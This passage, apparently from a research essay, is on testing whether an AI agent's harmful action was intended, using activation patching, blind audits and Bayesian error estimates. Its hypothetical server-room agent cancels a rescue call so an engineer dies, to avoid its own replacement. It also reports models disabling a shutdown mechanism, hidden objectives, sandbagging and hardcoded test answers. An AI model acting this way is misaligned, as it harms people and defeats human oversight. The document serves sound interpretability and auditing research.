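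Mueller endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's remedy of patching both ways between the runs, since adding either P or Q to the empty-room run would make the agent cancel. Patching the whole harm direction at every relevant position and layer also removes the need to find each copy separately, provided that all the copies use that direction.

It isn't clear how often this problem arises. Mueller pointed out in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although redundancy and backup components were well documented. In neural networks, several causes of the same output usually add up, so removing one has at least a small effect. Mueller also warned against joining separately measured links into a chain. Even if A influences B and B influences the action, A may have no overall effect on the action, for example because opposing routes cancel.

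The test can give the same null result when an agent has two motives that are each sufficient for its action. P and Q are two copies of one consideration, the engineer's death. Suppose instead that the agent represents the death only once but has two motives for cancelling: her death would prevent its replacement, and cutting off the rescue would keep its computing job running. Removing the harm representation removes the first motive, but the agent may still cancel because of the second. Removing every copy of the information about the death would not solve this, because the second motive would remain.

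The logit margin can often reveal the hidden motive. If the margin is −2 without either reason and each reason adds 4, the agent starts with a margin of 6 and cancels in 99.8% of runs. Removing the death lowers the margin to 2. The agent still cancels in 88% of runs, but the drop in the margin shows that the death was part of its reason, which is enough for intention under Duff's version of the plan-failure test.

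Taking away the computing job to see whether the death alone is enough to make the agent cancel the call could give a wrong answer. An agent that decided to cancel for the sake of the job might never have considered how the death would help it. Without the job, it might look for another reason and find the death, much as a backup component becomes active when the original is missing. The experiment would then show that the agent was willing to rely on the engineer's death, which is alarming, but not that it had done so when it cancelled the call.

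### Several accounts of one network

More than one explanation may fit the measurements, even if they are all correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

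They tried two common approaches. In the first, the researcher finds a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour, then works out what that part computes. Many different parts reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. In the second, the researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network's activations. Both algorithms they tried fit perfectly, meaning that every swap of internal values changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Each also fit in several places.

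The engineer's death in the server room can depend on an exclusive or. Suppose some buildings have a faulty gas system that suffocates her only if the agent lets the call through. She then dies if exactly one of two things is true: the agent cancels, or the building has the gas system. A model could predict her death by first working out what cancelling does in this building, which would mean representing the action-harm link. It could also check that at least one of the two things is true and that they aren't both true, without representing the link. If both accounts fit the same activations, the researcher can't say whether the model contains the link.

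Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the model, adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to agree. Wu and colleagues regard a similar ambiguity as an ordinary consequence of describing networks at a higher level. A network that computes x − x + x, for example, copies its input, and there are two ways to describe which part does the copying.

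For a verdict about harm, the accounts need to agree only on what the agent would have done if the engineer had been going to survive. If they all imply that it would have let the call through, it matters little which units carried out the computation. The ambiguity is serious when the accounts disagree about this, for instance when the agent needed her death on one account but only her absence on another. The researcher should then look for a prompt on which the accounts predict different actions, such as one in which she will survive but be away for a month. A model that reads ordinary text allows far more of these tests than the XOR network, which had only four possible inputs.

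### Maps that fit anything

The approach that starts from a proposed algorithm is part of the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers as a common language for research on model internals. The researcher needs a map between the algorithm's variables and the model's activations. Most researchers use linear maps, which treat each variable as a direction or a small set of directions, but the theory also allows nonlinear ones.

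Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that restriction, a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm. The proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, mainly that different inputs leave different hidden activations and that the hidden activations can produce every possible output. The map can then work roughly like a code book. It identifies the exact prompt from the activations, looks up what the algorithm would do, and chooses new activations that produce that answer. A match can therefore occur even if the model doesn't use the algorithm, because the map contains the algorithm's reasoning.

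Their experiments show that an algorithm can perfectly fit a model that can't do the algorithm's task. Using flexible maps, they matched an algorithm for GPT-2's name-completion task with 100% accuracy to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched it to the smallest Pythia models, which are trained but can't do it either. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit, so a map's complexity may still indicate something about what a model has learned.

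An unrestricted map would be useless for judging the server-room agent. If the agent cancels the alarm on every prompt in a set, its behavior matches both an algorithm that cancels because the engineer will die and one that ignores her and cancels every alarm. A flexible enough map could fit either algorithm to the agent, so the same agent would appear both to aim at her death and to be indifferent to it.

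Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it assumes that models store information linearly. If the model represents the link between action and harm in a more complicated way, a linear test may return a false negative. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

A linear map can also give a wrong result, since the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found were all linear. Whether the map is linear or not, a useful control is to repeat the whole search on a model with random weights, and again with an algorithm that the researcher knows is wrong. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the real agent is weak evidence. The researcher should also fix the map before changing the prompts, because a map that can be adjusted to fit every new case will pass any test.

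### Which errors matter most

The most dangerous error in testing for harm is using a direction that represents something else as well as harm. This can reverse the sign of the result while the model continues to work normally, and repeating the experiment only makes the wrong answer more precise. Controls with random directions don't reveal the error, because the chosen direction does influence the model's choice. The error is also likely, because harm, refusal and rule-breaking often occur together.

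Redundant information comes next because it can make a model that acted on the harm look as if it ignored it. Partial compensation is less serious than two fully sufficient causes, since it weakens the effect without removing it, but there is better evidence that it occurs in language models. Investigators should therefore be slower to conclude that knowledge of harm had no effect than that it had some. To conclude that it had none, they need evidence that no other copy or backup was available.

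Unnatural activations are probably more common than either problem, but they distort the results less if the researcher uses closely matched prompts and small interventions. Swapping the harmful and harmless tools is particularly useful here, because the effects of random damage or an accidental pathway are unlikely to follow the swap. Dormant directions are a smaller concern still, because they mainly affect tests of directions that a researcher found by searching for an effect inside an MLP, and the checks for them take little effort.

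The results on multiple explanations and unrestricted maps are the broadest in theory, but they are probably the least serious problem in practice. They would defeat a claim that the researcher had found the one algorithm behind the agent's choice, but to reach a verdict about harm, the researcher only needs to establish how the choice depended on what the agent represented about the engineer's death. The researcher can test that with a simple map and prompts for which the competing accounts make different predictions.

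## Checking the test against models whose aims are known

If an investigator patches the server-room agent and concludes that it cancelled the emergency call because the engineer would die, nobody yet knows how likely that conclusion is to be wrong. To measure the test's error rate, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They could create these by training models to treat harm in different ways, then having investigators apply the test without knowing which model is which.

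### Training the models

The researchers would fine-tune copies of one open model on simulated emergencies in which an agent can cancel a rescue call for a trapped engineer. Each prompt would contain three possible reasons to cancel: the engineer is about to replace the agent, rescuers would end a computing job by cutting the power, and a standing instruction tells the agent to clear alerts at night. Aim models would learn to cancel because the engineer's death will stop the replacement. Cost models would learn to cancel to protect the job, while treating her death as a reason against canceling. Inert models would learn to cancel because of the instruction, although they can describe what will happen to her.

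All the models should cancel equally often on the prompts that the investigators receive, so that behaviour on those prompts doesn't give the answer away. A referee would check the training on private prompts that each change one fact. These invented figures show what successful training might look like:

| Prompt | Aim models cancel | Cost models cancel | Inert models cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
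| The one investigators receive | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The engineer dies whatever the agent does | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| The job has already finished | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| There is no instruction to clear alerts | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The models must make different choices on at least some prompts. If they all made the same choices whatever anyone told them about the engineer, there would be little reason to call one of them an aim model.

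The prompt in which the trapped person dies anyway also catches a shortcut. A model might learn to cancel whenever the trapped person is the one due to replace it, without representing what cancelling does to her. It would then keep cancelling even when her death was certain, and the referee would discard it. Subtler shortcuts could still go undetected, so the researchers can't be completely sure that a large model is labelled correctly.

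The experiment needs two teams, because anyone who could run the private prompts could work out the labels. One team edits prompts and observes the models' behaviour. The other patches activations, and the software hides the model's choice from this team in every unpatched run except those on the shared prompts. Comparing their results would show whether patching adds anything to an ordinary behavioural test.

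### Blind audits of hidden behaviours

Investigators have searched for aims and habits trained into models without being told what they were, but they didn't have to distinguish harm a model seeks from harm it treats as a drawback. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in a reward system. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) cite that result and point out that human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. They therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had extra training not to admit it.

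The investigator questioned a target model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using activations.

Tools that read or changed activations helped on only some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, the tools lowered the rate by about four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty was worse still and cut the overall rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false leads.

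The server-room investigators would have an easier task in one respect, because they know what they are looking for, while the AuditBench investigator had to think of the right hypothesis. One of its targets hardcoded the answers to programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator never connected the two. However, the AuditBench investigator was allowed ten guesses, which is generous. Every model also had a hidden behavior to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

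False accusations can be common. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blind team looked for models that hid their abilities. The team at first judged only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. After further tests, it judged two of five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a good reason to include decoys. Some of the cost models and inert models should have alarming habits unrelated to their choices, such as a tendency to favor stories about suffocation.

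### Benchmarks for the methods

Researchers can be surer of the right answer in a small network they have trained to work in a particular way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used such a network, with a known circuit for the name-completion task, in *MIB*, a benchmark for research on model internals. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, random ranking scored 0.44, and patching the connections one at a time scored 0.28.

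That last result is surprising, because patching measures each connection's effect directly while the best method only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is slow. They also note that the effects of single connections may poorly predict the effect of changing several together. In GPT-2 small, patching did slightly better than all the other methods. Its bad score here shows that a direct measurement can still point to the wrong part of a network, though one bad score isn't enough to reject the method.

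Another part of the benchmark is closer to the harm test. The researchers proposed a variable that a model might use, swapped its value between two runs and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For multiple-choice questions, one variable was the position of the right answer. In Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, swaps had the predicted effect 77% of the time when made along directions trained for the purpose, 63% with selected individual units and 51% with sparse autoencoder features. Trained directions were the most accurate overall. This is a concern because the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues described came from the same kind of search.

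No method found the variable for carrying the one in Gemma-2's two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not use that variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. An investigator who found that harm had no effect on the server-room agent's action would face the same two explanations.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in Gemma-2 models and of steering the models to write about them. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and detection scores, as AUROC, from 0 to 1:

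| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with features chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model worked far better than steering it with any of these directions, and a difference of means beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was the worst at steering, so an investigator can't assume that a direction that detects harm well will also change the agent's choice. The steering ranking may not apply to the server room, though, because it measures how well a method puts a concept into the text, while the harm test involves removing a representation and observing an action.

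Reading activations without changing them seems to provide weak evidence about causes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines unexpected behaviours found in ordinary transcripts. The researchers measured how often each behaviour occurred before and after an edit to the prompt, and asked AI agents to predict whether the edit would change it. Agents with a tool for reading activations did no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them.

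The behaviours were mostly simple and the agents could only read activations, so the result isn't evidence against patching, but it bears on claims that a model "knew" it was concealing something. Karvonen and colleagues would treat causal claims based on reading activations as suggestive until someone changes the prompt or the activations. Their method also gives the harm test a second source of known answers, because researchers can measure how editing a prompt changes a model's behaviour without specially training the model.

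### Why an implanted aim may be easier to find

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves a trace in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning changed the activations of 33 models, using only the first few tokens of text unrelated to the training. When they added the average change to a model's activations as it wrote, the output resembled the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to produce recipes.

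An AI investigator given these differences identified the broad training topic for 91% of the models. The best investigator without them identified it for 39%, despite putting 50 prompts to each model. Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted. When every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time.

An investigator could therefore discover that the server-room models were trained on examples of dying engineers without learning anything about why the models cancel. If only the aim models had seen so many deaths, the investigator could label them correctly from the topic alone, and the test's error rate would look much too low. All three kinds of model should train on the same emergencies, with the same number of deaths and cancellations, and differ only in which facts predict the choice.

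Mixing unrelated text into the training data also helps. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, investigators could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic of the narrow data when it was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. In some models, the mixture also weakened what the training was meant to teach, so the referee would have to repeat the private checks.

An aim that arose during ordinary training might not leave such a trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad training for chat. Such an aim might also depend on context, or draw on many representations that the model uses for other things. A false-negative rate measured on implanted aims therefore probably understates how often the test would miss natural ones.

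### The protocol

The investigators would apply the same procedure to every model:

1. Before receiving the models, they publish the expected signs. Removing the action-harm link should make aim models cancel less often and cost models more often, and leave inert models unchanged. They also fix the smallest change in logit margin that counts, and when they will give no verdict.
2. They write minimal pairs in several wordings. They use half of them to find a candidate direction for the link, by difference of means, and keep the rest for testing.
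3. They patch that direction both ways between the paired runs, and keep the patch on while the agent reasons.
4. They patch separately the route from the death to its benefit for the agent and the route from the death to reluctance.
5. They repeat the experiment with control directions, including a refusal direction.
6. They apply the patch at several strengths and plot a dose-response curve.
7. They remove the other copies of the harm information together with the first.
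8. They try scenarios that played no part in steps 2 to 7, such as an agent that can block a patient's medicine, without adjusting anything.
9. They compare their verdict with that of the team that only edited prompts.

Comparing the harm direction with random directions is a weak test. Minder and colleagues point out that a random direction may have almost no effect simply because later layers hardly use it. They recommend using the difference between the activations at two randomly chosen token positions as the control instead, because it probably lies among directions that the model does use. If the harm direction's effect does not exceed that of 95% of such controls, the investigators should give no verdict. If the effect disappears once they remove the refusal component, they should check whether the harm information caused the refusal.

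For the dose-response curve, let h·v be the strength of the candidate direction v in the original run and h′·v its strength in the other run. The partly patched activation is:

h + α[(h′·v) − (h·v)]v

Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 gives the full patch. In the earlier example of version B, where the death is a side effect, the full patch raised cancelling from 30% to 70%, moving the margin from about −0.85 to 0.85. If the effect on the margin is roughly proportional to α, setting α to 0.5 should bring cancelling to about 50%. An effect that appears only when α is well above 1 may come from an unnatural activation. Plotting the effect against α would also reveal reversals like the one Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview's risk feature.

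Joint removal matters most when the first patch has no effect. The investigators train a new probe on the remaining activity, remove the direction it finds, and repeat until no linear probe can detect the link. Each removal does some damage, so they should remove the same number of control directions for comparison. If the removals still have no effect, that is reasonable evidence that the knowledge is inert, though a nonlinear copy could remain.

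When the two teams disagree, the investigators should give no verdict until a new scenario shows why. They shouldn't simply prefer the patching result, because an edited prompt may have alerted the model to a test, or the patch may have opened a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The researchers should report how often the test ends without a verdict, because a test that works only on easy models could otherwise look very accurate.

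### How much a positive result is worth

Suppose the experiment shows that the protocol flags 70% of aim models and, wrongly, 20% of the others. Suppose also that 20% of suspicious cancellations by deployed agents really do aim at harm. All three figures are invented. Out of 100 such cancellations, the test would flag 14 of the 20 that aim at harm and 16 of the 80 that don't. The probability that a flagged agent aimed at harm is:

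(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 0.47

A positive result more than doubles the probability, but the agent is still slightly more likely not to have aimed at harm.

| Evidence | Probability that the agent aimed at harm |
| --- | --- |
| No test | 0.20 |
| One negative result | 0.09 |
| One positive result | 0.47 |
| Two positives with independent errors | 0.75 |
| Two positives with shared errors | 0.52 |

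If the two methods' errors are independent, the calculation squares both rates, giving 0.20 × 0.49 = 0.098 against 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032. Errors are independent here if one method wrongly flagging a model makes the other no more likely than usual to do the same. Patching and steering along the same harm direction would fall far short of this condition, because a direction contaminated with refusal would mislead both. The last row assumes that the second method repeats a false positive 70% of the time and a correct positive 85% of the time. The second test then raises the probability that a positive is correct by only five percentage points.

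Patching and prompt editing probably share fewer errors, but both depend on the same scenarios. The experiment can measure how often they make the same errors. Among 40 cost and inert models, two independent methods would both wrongly flag the same one or two on average. If both wrongly flagged the same five or six, a positive result from the second method would add little evidence to a positive from the first.

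The error rates would be uncertain too. With 20 models of each kind, the test might flag 14 of the aim models and eight of the other 40. The 95% confidence intervals would then run from about 48% to 85% for the true positive rate and from 10% to 35% for the false positive rate, so the figure of 0.47 could be as low as 0.26 or as high as 0.67. Even this range may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the models were independent examples, when they all come from one base model and may share its peculiarities.

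### Research, incident inquiries and courts

Researchers could still use a test this inaccurate to estimate how often harm is the aim. If it flagged 300 of 1,000 cancellations, the estimated share that aimed at harm would be (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 20%, although researchers couldn't tell which ones. For a single model, researchers should publish the two error rates with the verdict so that readers with a different prior can work out their own posterior. A positive result would raise a prior of 1% to only about 3%.

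An incident inquiry starts with one alarming action, which may have an innocent cause. *Model Incrimination*, a study of how to establish whether bad intent lies behind a model's behaviour, notes that confusion can be such a cause and provides six simulated environments for practising these investigations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes cases collected for a similar purpose. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. They had been unsure whether the problems or the instruction took priority, and the behaviour disappeared when researchers told them that the instruction did. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences. Investigators should test explanations like these before settling on a prior.

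The company can act without certainty. Suppose leaving an agent that aims at harm in charge of the alarms would be ten times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one. Removal is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the agent aims at harm is above 1 in 11. A positive result easily justifies removal, and after a negative result the decision is close. The company needs better evidence to decide how to retrain the agent, because clearer instructions might fix a confused model but not one that aims at the engineer's death.

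A criminal court would ask a narrower question. Ashton notes, in an article proposing legal definitions of intent for algorithms, that software can't commit a crime under current law, so a finding about the agent would matter mainly for its owner. It might, for example, be evidence of what the owner knew. If a company saw a positive test and then gave the agent control of the alarms, it would find it harder to claim ignorance, even if the test had left the probability at 0.47.

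Ashton thinks internal evidence could make intent easier to judge in algorithms than in people. In an English murder case, the trial judge told jurors that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look at his intent. Ashton replies that one can look inside an algorithm, and that what it foresaw is presumably there to observe. That is too optimistic for language models, because anyone with access can observe the activations, but working out what they represent requires the tests whose error rates nobody knows. Ashton acknowledges that some algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

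Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, a person acts purposely if causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain. The law treats a necessary means as directly intended, so "harm as aim" is the test result relevant to purpose. A person can intend a death that is unlikely, so the protocol should include scenarios in which cancelling would probably not kill her.

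Researchers need a different test for what an agent knew. Ashton expects courts to find oblique intent easier to establish in an algorithm, because they wouldn't have to identify its aim. But the aim, cost and inert models all know that she will die, so the sign of a patch's effect can't separate agents that know this from agents that don't. To measure errors about knowledge, researchers would have to add models that believe the cancel tool only silences a buzzer. They would also have to measure how certain the death seemed to the agent, since an agent that represents a small risk of death isn't practically certain of it.

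Judges in England and Wales tell jurors not to infer oblique intent unless they "feel sure" that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant appreciated this. The direction gives no percentage, but neither 0.47 nor 0.75 seems high enough to count as being sure, whether the question is purpose or knowledge. If we use 95% as the threshold for illustration, one positive result would raise a prior of 0.20 to that level only if the false-positive rate were below about 0.9%. Showing that the rate is that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 325 cost and inert models with no false positives, and the models would have to resemble the agent in the case.
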